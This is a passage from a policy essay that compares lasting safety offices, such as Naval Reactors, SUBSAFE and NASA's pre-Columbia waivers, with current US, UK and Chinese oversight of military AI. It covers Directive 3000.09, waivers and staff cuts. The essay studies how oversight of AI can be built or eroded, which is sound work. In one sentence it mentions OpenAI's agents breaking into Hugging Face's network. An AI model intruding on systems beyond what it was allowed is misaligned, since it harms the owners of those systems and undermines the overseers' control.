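Naval Reactors also has the staff to form its own judgements. NASA (2003) compared its methods with the Navy's and counted about 300 engineers among the 380 people at the office's headquarters. Two laboratories with some 5,500 employees worked only for the office. The main contractors earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, so they gained nothing extra by finishing early. Naval Reactors still takes its own budget request to Congress, as Admiral William Houston did in April (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

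Control over training may explain why the reactor engineers kept more authority than the bomb designers. Los Alamos lost its argument for custody of the bombs once soldiers had learned to maintain them. Sailors learned to run reactors too, but Naval Reactors oversaw their schools, which trained about 3,000 people a year. Its director interviewed every officer who applied and decided whom to accept. The Navy therefore still depended on the engineers as its sailors grew more skilled, because the engineers decided who was qualified to run a reactor.

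The director can learn of problems from several sources. According to NASA, the captains of nuclear ships write to the director every quarter, or every month during maintenance. The heads of the field offices and the main contractors each speak privately with the director at least once every two weeks. If a captain hid a reactor fault, the director could still hear about it from someone else.

By 2003 the Navy had run reactors for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a reactor accident. This is strong evidence of safety, although it does not rule out some risk. If accidents happened at random, once in every 1,800 reactor-years on average, the chance of seeing none in 5,400 would be:

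**e^(−5,400/1,800) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent**

Naval Reactors was then responsible for 103 reactors, so that rate would mean about one accident every 17 years. The record makes a much higher rate unlikely.

Naval Reactors is independent of the officers who want the ship at sea, but it designs the reactors it judges, so it is not the separate safety office that many reformers have in mind. NASA's reviewers found that safety was so much a part of everyone's work there that a separate safety office was unnecessary. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a government body that trained the models, taught the military to use them and set the limits on their use.

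### Submarine certification after the Thresher

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. About 3,000 of its pipe joints had to withstand the full pressure of the sea, according to testimony to Congress (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003). At the Thresher's last shipyard visit, inspectors checked 145 of these joints with a new ultrasonic test, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests about 420 bad joints in all, but the Thresher went to sea. Sullivan testified that one or more joints probably burst, after which spray shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

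The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June it created SUBSAFE, a certification programme for submarine safety. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the Navy kept limits on each submarine's depth and manoeuvres until it passed independent recertification. So even for submarines already in service, those who wanted to dive deeper had to show that it was safe.

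SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out and gets a flooding submarine back to the surface. Sullivan, whose office set its technical requirements, described how a submarine earns its certificate:

1. The Navy writes the safety requirements for design, materials, construction and testing into the shipyard's contract.
2. Workers sign a record of each weld, part and test. Without the record there is no certificate, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".
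3. Government supervisors review the records, and auditors check a sample of them against the equipment in the submarine.
4. The programme manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior official. Representatives of the technical authority and the safety office must be in the room and agree.
5. The submarine goes on sea trials. After a second review, the Navy can clear it for unrestricted operations.

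Any participant in the fourth step can stop the process until the others have resolved the problem. The senior official who signs also runs submarine programmes, so the independent check comes from the engineers and the safety office, who must consent. Programme managers cannot relax a requirement on their own, because only engineers with formal authority over that subject can approve an exception.

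The certification must be maintained. Whenever workers open up a certified system, they must record the work, test the system and restore it to the certified standard. Inspectors also re-examine critical equipment at fixed intervals, and the Navy's permission for unrestricted diving depends on those inspections.

From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the 40 years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certificate, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired SUBSAFE's oversight committee, wrote that no certified submarine was lost in the programme's first 50 years. Certification does not explain the whole improvement, because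 for most of the earlier period nuclear submarines did not exist and the Navy sailed much older designs.

SUBSAFE also began to decline, as the doubters would predict. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success" and people treating standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up an independent office in 1985 to strengthen the audits, and its auditors found discrepancies in certified systems. The Challenger accident the following January added urgency. The Navy tightened the programme without a submarine loss to prompt it, so decline is a real danger but can be reversed. Sullivan was still worried in 2003, when staff cuts threatened his supply of engineers.

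### How waivers became routine at NASA

NASA knew about the Navy's methods before it lost Columbia. On December 20, 2002, its reviewers delivered NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), which praised the submarine programme for its minimal use of waivers and its separate office for checking compliance. Columbia broke up six weeks later. By then the shuttle's waivers had multiplied through a series of small steps, which the Columbia board's findings make it possible to reconstruct:

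1. NASA listed the items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. There were 4,222.
2. If NASA could not redesign or replace one of them, it granted a waiver and wrote down its reasons. In the end 3,233 items, or 77 percent, had waivers.
3. The reasons leaned towards approval. A review in 1988 found few consistent criteria and a bias towards proving that the design was safe.
4. Shuttles came home, and later hazard reports cited "experience from previous flights" as grounds for accepting the risk.
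5. Managers rarely reopened old decisions, even after ten years.
6. The list became too long to use. Only the most expert users could search the waiver section of the database.

When three-quarters of the most dangerous items have a waiver, a new waiver request looks ordinary. An engineer who objects has to explain why this item is different from thousands of others.

NASA came to accept foam strikes in a similar way, with even less paperwork. Two flights before Columbia's final mission, foam came off the fuel tank and hit a booster rocket. At the review for the next flight, managers repeated their earlier reasons for considering foam harmless. That flight returned safely, and nobody mentioned the strike at the review for Columbia's mission. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission management team looked up the reasoning used to approve the previous launch and called it "lousy".

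NASA's safety staff were in a poor position to interrupt this. The shuttle's programme manager had only one safety employee and bought further help from the space centres' safety offices. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety. Headquarters relied on this official for an independent review before each launch, even though the official was in effect reviewing their own work.

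In July 2002 a task force warned that NASA had no independent safety office that could halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such an office one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia board thought the idea imperfect but wanted an office that could stop launch preparations or step in during a flight. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, did not want to depend on good managers once "cost and schedule pressures have resumed", SpaceNews reported.

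### Expired certificates in Japan

The Navy did not hold its destroyers to the standard it set for its submarines. In June 2017 the USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship near Japan, killing seven sailors. In August the USS John S. McCain hit a merchant vessel, and ten died, according to the broadcaster VOA.

Crews were supposed to hold current certificates in seamanship and various kinds of warfare. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 37 percent of the certificates for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. CNN (2017) reported that the figure had been 7 percent in January 2015 and that more than two-thirds of the expired certificates were at least five months out of date. Those made up about a quarter of all the certificates. Some reports, including VOA's, mistook the 37 percent for a share of the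 ships.

According to GAO, the Navy had doubled the number of ships based overseas since 2006, because ships already in the region can respond quickly to a crisis. But it had set aside no dedicated training periods in the schedules of the cruisers and destroyers in Japan. Crews that were always needed at sea had no time to renew their certificates, which lapsed while the ships kept operating. Once many ships were in this position, a commander who kept one in port for training would have been asking for an exception.

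These figures show that ships sailed with expired certificates, though they do not prove that an expired certificate caused either collision. A submarine with an overdue inspection, by contrast, loses the basis for unrestricted diving. The same Navy ran both systems, so its general attitude to safety cannot explain the difference. It may find rules for pipes easier to enforce than rules for training, which competes with missions for a crew's time. An AI safety office would have to oversee both the technology and the training, because a model that passes its tests can still do harm if the staff using it have not learned how it fails.

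### Britain's Military Aviation Authority

Britain created a new regulator after a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, exploded over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard were killed. In October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published his review of the loss, subtitled "A Failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities".

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. AI developers may one day have to write safety cases for military models, and they too could complete the document without finding the hazard.

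The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). The most important was to create a single regulator for military flying, outside the separate commands of the army, navy and air force. That regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), opened on April 1, 2010, under a three-star officer. The MAA describes itself as an "independent, autonomous regulatory body", according to the MAA External Audit Panel. The reforms also made officers known as "duty holders" personally accountable for the safety of the flying they oversee.

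The authority writes the rules for military flying and audits the people who have to follow them. That gives it considerable influence, but does not establish that it can ground an aircraft over a commander's objection. The defence secretary accepted its creation with one adjustment, concerning the authority that releases aircraft for service. Outsiders audited the regulator itself in 2012 and 2014, as Haddon-Cave had wanted. These audits are a useful safeguard against the slow decline that the Navy found in SUBSAFE. The regulator is much younger than the Navy's programmes, so it is weaker evidence that such offices last.

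### The features compared

The table sets out six features that might help an office to keep its power. A question mark means that the answer is uncertain.

| | Naval Reactors | SUBSAFE | Military Aviation Authority | Surface ships in Japan, 2017 | NASA before Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Yes: an order that only Congress can change | No: the Navy's own directives | No: a minister's decision | No: the Navy's own rules | Partly: Congress required safety offices in 1967 |
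| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes | ? | Not in practice | On paper: headquarters safety staff signed each flight certificate |
| Separate budget | Yes | Largely shielded from budget pressure | ? | ? | No |
| Fixed tenure | Eight years | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Own engineers | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Too few for independent analysis |
| Access to the top | Yes: two secretaries | Yes: a committee of admirals | Yes: a senior ministry official | ? | Yes: the head of NASA |

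NASA's safety office had some backing from Congress, signed off on every launch and could report directly to the head of the agency. But it lacked its own funding and enough engineers to challenge the shuttle programme's analysis. SUBSAFE had no statute or fixed term, but it had engineers and protection from budget pressure, and it kept its power. This evidence suggests that money and engineers matter more than formal position in the organisation, though five cases that differ in so many other ways cannot establish this.

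The Atomic Energy Commission does not fit this conclusion well. It had a statute, its own laboratories, direct access to the president and physical possession of the bombs, yet it still lost custody of them, perhaps because its power slowed commanders down without protecting them from much. A submarine captain's life, by contrast, depends on a sound hull, and the Navy's designers and senior managers routinely go along on sea trials. But sailors on destroyers also die in collisions, and their certificates lapsed anyway, so shared danger alone is not enough.

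For AI, this suggests that an office will find it easier to block a model that might send a convoy into a minefield than one that might mistake a foreign ambulance for a truck, because only the first mistake would harm the commander's own troops.

### The choice of famous cases

A sceptic can object that Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE are famous because they worked. The Columbia board looked for programmes that had "strived for accident-free performance and have, by and large, achieved it". If, hypothetically, 40 offices had their own money and engineers but only ten kept their power, someone who studied only those ten would conclude that this arrangement always works, when it works a quarter of the time.

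The objection is right about success rates, because without a list of all the technical offices that ever held a veto, nobody can say what share of them kept it. The two programmes can still refute the stronger claim that every such office must fail, since one lasting exception would be enough.

Comparisons within one organisation are less affected by this problem, because the organisation is equally famous on both sides. The Navy lost far fewer submarines after 1963 than before, and it enforced certificates on submarines but not on destroyers. The Aerospace Corporation, a less famous non-profit research centre, provides similar evidence. It independently checks rockets before the US Air Force launches them, with about 2,200 technical staff and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The Columbia board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches under this system, compared with 14.6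 percent for commercial launches. The board credited the checks with much of the difference, but the two groups may also have used different rockets and spent different amounts on each launch.

### Models that change every few months

A submarine serves for decades, but developers may replace an AI model several times a year. An office that took years to certify each version would approve only obsolete ones, and commanders would soon bypass it.

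SUBSAFE's rules changed faster than this comparison suggests. The Navy amended them 37 times in the first 11 years, or about once every three and a half months, before collecting them in a manual in 1974. It later adapted them to computer-steered submarines. Inspection is the harder problem for AI. When workers replace a valve on a submarine, they have to recertify the valve and whatever they disturbed to reach it. A new version of a model replaces all the old weights, so testers cannot assume that any earlier test result still holds.

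Much of this depends on staffing. Suppose four suppliers each deliver a new version every three months, and one team needs ten weeks to test a version. The office then has 16 versions a year to test, which takes 160 weeks of work, so three teams would fall slightly behind and four would keep up. Commanders would always be using models about ten weeks older than the newest. That delay matters little in peacetime, but it might matter more in a war against an enemy with newer models. SUBSAFE offers little guidance here, because the Navy has not fought a long war at sea since the programme began.

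A narrow scope like SUBSAFE's would also help an AI office. SUBSAFE's engineers assess only whether a submarine will keep water out and come back up, not whether it will succeed in its mission. An AI office could likewise concentrate on which weapons and databases a model can reach, whether a person can switch it off, and whether the unit using it can work without it. Those parts of a system need not change each time a supplier delivers new weights. The office would still have to test the model's accuracy for the most dangerous uses.

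The depth limits the Navy set in 1963 may be the most useful precedent. A submarine without a certificate could still sail in shallower water, so the Navy could keep using submarines it did not yet fully trust. A safety office could likewise let staff use a new model to summarise reports straight away, but not to rank targets until the tests were complete. A commander would then lose less when the office refused approval, and would have less reason to fight the decision. The limit on the model would be harder to monitor, because no instrument like a submarine's depth gauge would show that an officer had started choosing targets from the model's summaries.

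## Who inside governments can restrict military AI now

The Navy's depth limits worked because its engineers could refuse permission to dive deeper, and captains had to comply. No American office has that power over military AI in general. Three senior officials can refuse a weapon that chooses its own targets, and security officials can keep a model off a Pentagon network. Most of what frontier models do for the armed forces, including suggesting targets for an officer to approve, is subject to neither check.

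### Weapons that choose their own targets

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

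Such a weapon needs approval twice. Three officials must all agree each time, so any one of them can block it. Before formal development, they are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings have changed so much that the first approval no longer covers it.

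The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review, though not the separate legal review, in cases of urgent military need. One political appointee can therefore bypass all three reviewers when commanders most want the weapon. Secretaries of defense once had a similar power to approve nuclear safety rules without the Atomic Energy Commission's consent.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises and the targets are objects rather than people. The AI-guided laser in Michael's scenario, which fires at drones over a base while people there sleep, would probably qualify if someone were supervising it. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed drones or mines, so a military unit would not need approval under it to send AI agents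 to break into a foreign network, the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask the operator. The operator must also have a clear way to switch off its functions, which gives the operator considerable practical authority. Test officials watch for changes that require new tests, but an order to stop using a weapon would come from a commander or a senior official. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

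Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited the directive and said that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human action. The official may be describing current practice, but a commander who changed that practice would not necessarily violate the directive.

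### Models that only advise

Suppose a language model reads intercepted messages and ranks 50 buildings as possible targets, and an officer approves each strike. Because the officer selects the targets, the model is not an autonomous weapon. It is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which needs no senior review. If it is not part of a weapon, the directive does not cover it. This holds whether the officer spends an hour or 18 seconds on each building.

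This gap covers much of the military's current use of frontier models. NOTUS mentions reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. That is an average of one attack every 86 seconds, too fast for anyone outside the command to review them one by one. An outside office could have influenced the attacks only beforehand, by testing the model or limiting which decisions it could inform.

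Some analysts want the directive to cover more software. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington policy institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the directive's definition already depends on what a system does, though people still apply it only to drones and munitions. They want it to cover any software that can select targets and direct a strike by itself. This would include a program that commands a swarm, but it would still exclude a system in which an officer clicks "approve" 1,000 times a day. A more cautious article in Just Security recommends tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

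On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No revised text is publicly known as of early December, so the update is either overdue or secret. The committees that oversee the Pentagon may know more, because the 2024 defence authorisation act requires the secretary to notify them of changes within 30 days.

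Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the policy's 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. His argument is persuasive for faults that would make a weapon miss or hit friendly troops, but less so for a model that mistakes a foreign ambulance for a truck, because the commander may never learn of the mistake. Horowitz himself wants Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

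### Testing as a barrier

The Pentagon's general policy on AI now puts speed first. In a strategy issued on January 9, the Department of War (2026) ordered an "AI-first" force, with seven lead projects due to give their first demonstrations within six months. One would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Another would give leading models to all three million of the Pentagon's military and civilian staff.

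The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, along with slow contracting and slow network approvals. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute. In remarks published by Air University, Hegseth said the Pentagon now treats such barriers "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

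There is a reasonable case for this, since a long test is wasted on a model that its developer soon replaces. The strategy also calls for constant field experiments, with feedback from operators within days. These will reveal some faults sooner than laboratory tests would.

The strategy calls for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, but a ten-week test takes more than twice that long. It requires officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, though the public text sets no error rate above which a model must stay out of service.

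The strategy also requires people to justify caution. An office that refuses the Chief Digital and AI Office's request for data must explain why within seven days. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A unit that practised working without its models, in case an engineer had to stop them, might risk its budget.

It is unclear whether the board could waive Directive 3000.09. As Rosen notes, the directive is internal policy, so it falls within the board's general power over non-statutory requirements. But the strategy does not mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. The board cannot waive an act of Congress, so it matters which safety rules Congress has put into law.

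### One under secretary with several jobs

The under secretary for research and engineering runs the Barrier Removal Board. Emil Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum in which he called the company a risk. Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary also oversees standards for safety certification, evaluates early tests of autonomous weapons and gives one of the three approvals these weapons need before development. The January strategy adds monthly reports on how quickly the lead projects are moving. The board that investigated the Columbia shuttle accident objected to the same mixture of schedule and safety duties at NASA.

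The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which reports to the under secretary, has a similar conflict. Under the 2023 directive, it evaluates AI in weapons, issues guidance on testing and advises the secretary. The 2026 defence act put its head in charge of a team that assesses models. But under the January strategy, the office is to act as a "Wartime CDAO" and rank projects by speed and impact. It can recommend against a model or decline to buy one, but no published rule gives it a veto over another part of the Pentagon.

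The office also depends on suppliers for some of its information. The contracts that The Intercept obtained require OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to provide "risk forecasting" about their own future models. The stated reason is that the developers know best what is coming, which is probably true. Khlaaf called this arrangement a conflict of interest and wants independent assessments instead. The Pentagon could use the forecasts safely if it had enough engineers to check them.

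The "authorization to operate" is the closest thing to an off switch for an ordinary chatbot. Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official has to accept its security risks and sign the authorization. The official can refuse, or withdraw the authorization later, and administrators then have to remove the software. But the official mainly checks whether the system would leak data or let in an intruder, so a secure model could be approved even if it confuses two kinds of vehicle. The January strategy calls for offices to accept one another's authorizations more quickly, so fewer officials will look closely at each system.

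### Fewer people to find the faults

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The director reports directly to the secretary of defense and to Congress, approves the plans for realistic tests of major weapons, and judges the results. The Pentagon normally cannot begin full production of a major weapon until these tests are finished.

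Even so, the director has no veto. The secretary can still buy a weapon after a damning report, though members of Congress will know what the tests found. The law was also written for tanks and aircraft, which take years to reach full production. An AI model that the Pentagon rents from a developer as a service may never go through that process.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found redundant work that no law required. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. That could leave the office with too few engineers to challenge what it is told, like NASA's safety staff before the Columbia disaster.

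The Pentagon has also cut the staff who study harm to civilians. In 2022, Congress wrote into law a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which collected lessons from past strikes and trained commanders to avoid repeating mistakes. In early 2025, the Pentagon moved to close the centre and a related policy office. These staff could not stop a strike, but a model's logs show only what the model identified, so people still have to find out what a strike actually hit.

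The school in Iran shows why that work matters for AI. According to NOTUS, the building was labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. If so, even a model that made no mistakes of its own could have repeated the error by relying on the same records. An investigator might have traced the error to those records and found other mislabelled buildings.

### The June memorandum

Trump's order to revise the directive is part of a wider policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden memorandum that came with a framework prohibiting some uses of AI and requiring extra safeguards for others. NSPM-11 leaves commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use. It also orders agencies to make sure AI systems are controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

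The memorandum's clearest restriction applies to companies. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. Suppliers also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safety stack. If the company updated its classifiers and they blocked a request during an operation, it would be preventing a use. Either the Pentagon approves such changes in advance, which would give OpenAI less discretion than it claims, or the contract needs an exception. The government redacted the section on oversight, which might settle this.

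Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. The public text has no comparable procedure for deploying a model before its tests are complete. It requires "rigorous" testing but does not specify who may reject a model that fails.

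A later document might fill that gap. The memorandum gave officials 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex, and 120 days to propose standard test methods. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a leading role in writing those methods. It is also a customer and began to deploy Anthropic's Mythos in April.

Civil-liberties groups expect little from the memorandum's safeguards. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The memorandum creates no legal rights, so it alone doesn't allow anyone to enforce those safeguards in court.

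### Testers and requests from outside the Pentagon

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, partly for national security risks. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The center has no power to make a developer withdraw a model or to make the military stop using one.

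White House arrangements with developers are also informal. After the July break-ins, officials and companies began working on secret safety measures. Tucker reported in August that lawmakers had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Companies were also proposing ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The safety measures may work well, but because they are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they include a way to stop a model that the military is using.

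In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

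This was a request, and the companies chose which parts to meet. The request shows that an agency inside the Pentagon will ask for a halt when it fears what a model can do. But officials had a strong reason to be careful, because broken encryption would expose the government's own secrets. The request is therefore weak evidence that they would act as quickly if a model endangered foreign civilians.

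### What Congress may add

The most relevant proposals are in the defence authorisation act for 2027. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a text that would write the review of autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the weapons would have to let people intervene or shut them down, be able to fall back to manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The text would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Most of these provisions came from a Democratic bill and were accepted by the Republican majority, though the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

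If the review were written into law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, because the board can waive only requirements that are not in a statute. That may be the text's most useful effect. Officials who answer to the secretary would still make the decision. The text would also require the test director to check that these weapons work against an adapting enemy, while the director's office is losing budget. NOTUS reports that the text would require human judgment in planning attacks, but the text does not define how much, so the officer with 18 seconds might still comply.

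None of this was law as of the latest public reports on the act. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared that version with the Senate committee's. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged members of Congress to include strong guardrails in the final act.

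The Pentagon is setting up a new command without waiting for Congress to authorise it. On September 30, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Such a command needs authorisation from Congress, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The officials setting it up want it working by October 2027. According to their November 30 memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

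Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to train and equip forces. Under Directive 3000.09, the services develop their own autonomous weapons and carry out much of the testing. A command that both helped build these weapons and led their use would have a strong incentive to judge them ready. The three outside approvals would then matter more, as would who can waive them.

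Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI more broadly. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes them as they stood on December 4, when none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- **FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would give the regulator power to evaluate models and block dangerous ones, but would not itself set binding federal safety standards.
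- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

As Transformer describes them, these powers would apply to developers and their models, so they would affect military use only indirectly. A Commerce official might keep a dangerous model off the market, but could not tell a commander to stop using an approved model to rank targets. If a developer supplied an unreleased model to the Pentagon alone, Commerce's power to block it would depend on whether the law counted that as a release. The proposals could still help a military safety office, because evaluators inside the companies might find faults early and an approval process would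 leave time for testing before the Pentagon's 30 days began.

### American offices against the lasting ones

The table checks the American offices for the features that helped the Navy's programmes keep their power.

| | Reviewers of autonomous weapons | Test director | Chief Digital and AI Office | Commerce Department's center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Pentagon directive | Act of Congress | Pentagon orders, with some tasks from Congress | Department decision |
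| Power to refuse | Yes | Test plans only | None over other offices | No |
| Who can overrule it | Deputy secretary | Secretary | Under secretary and those above | Developers can decline to take part |
| Separate budget | No | Yes, but the Pentagon wants to cut it by two-thirds | No | No |
| Fixed tenure | Only the vice chairman, whom the president can still remove | No | No | No |
| Own engineers | Borrowed from other offices | About half as many staff as before 2025 | Yes | Yes |
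| Access to the top | Yes | Yes: the secretary and Congress | Mostly through the under secretary | The commerce secretary |

No office overseeing military AI combines the legal protection, engineers and power to refuse that Naval Reactors has. The test director has the strongest legal protection but cannot stop anything. The reviewers of autonomous weapons can refuse approval, but one official can waive their review, and they do not review models that only give advice.

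On the fourth disagreement, the evidence is against the view that present institutions already give officials a serious technical check. Supporters of the Pentagon's approach could rightly answer that commanders, lawyers and testers still have to do their jobs, and that most of them want their weapons to work. But an engineer who thinks a deployed model is dangerous still has to persuade someone under orders to move faster.

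### Britain and China

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 on making AI dependable. They are broader than Directive 3000.09 because they cover AI across defence, including planning tools and office software. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who answers for the ethical and safety risks of its AI. A British model that only advised on targets would therefore have a named official responsible for it.

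But that official belongs to the organisation that wants to use the model, and the ministry can rewrite JSP 936 without asking Parliament. The Military Aviation Authority is more independent, but it regulates flying. An AI system that steered an aircraft would have to meet its requirements, while the decision to restrict one that drafted a list of targets would rest mostly with the senior officer of the organisation using it. Britain also relies on American suppliers. Rosen warns that the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which no British official chose, could create legal and financial trouble for allies that had built Claude into shared systems.

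China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party rather than the state. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands them, and political commissars share authority with commanders inside units. An order from the top could quickly end the military's use of a model. But if the Party wants to keep using it, an engineer who objects has no independent court or legislature to turn to. A Chinese company that publicly refused the military would take a far greater risk than Anthropic did when it refused the US military.

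According to Rosen, Chinese state-affiliated commentators treated the Anthropic dispute as proof that China gains from binding its companies to its military. This approach may well get models into service faster. But if Sagan is right that people hide mistakes when reporting them invites blame, officials in a system that punishes disloyalty harshly will have trouble finding out that a model is failing. China publishes too little about how it tests military AI for outsiders to judge how often that happens.
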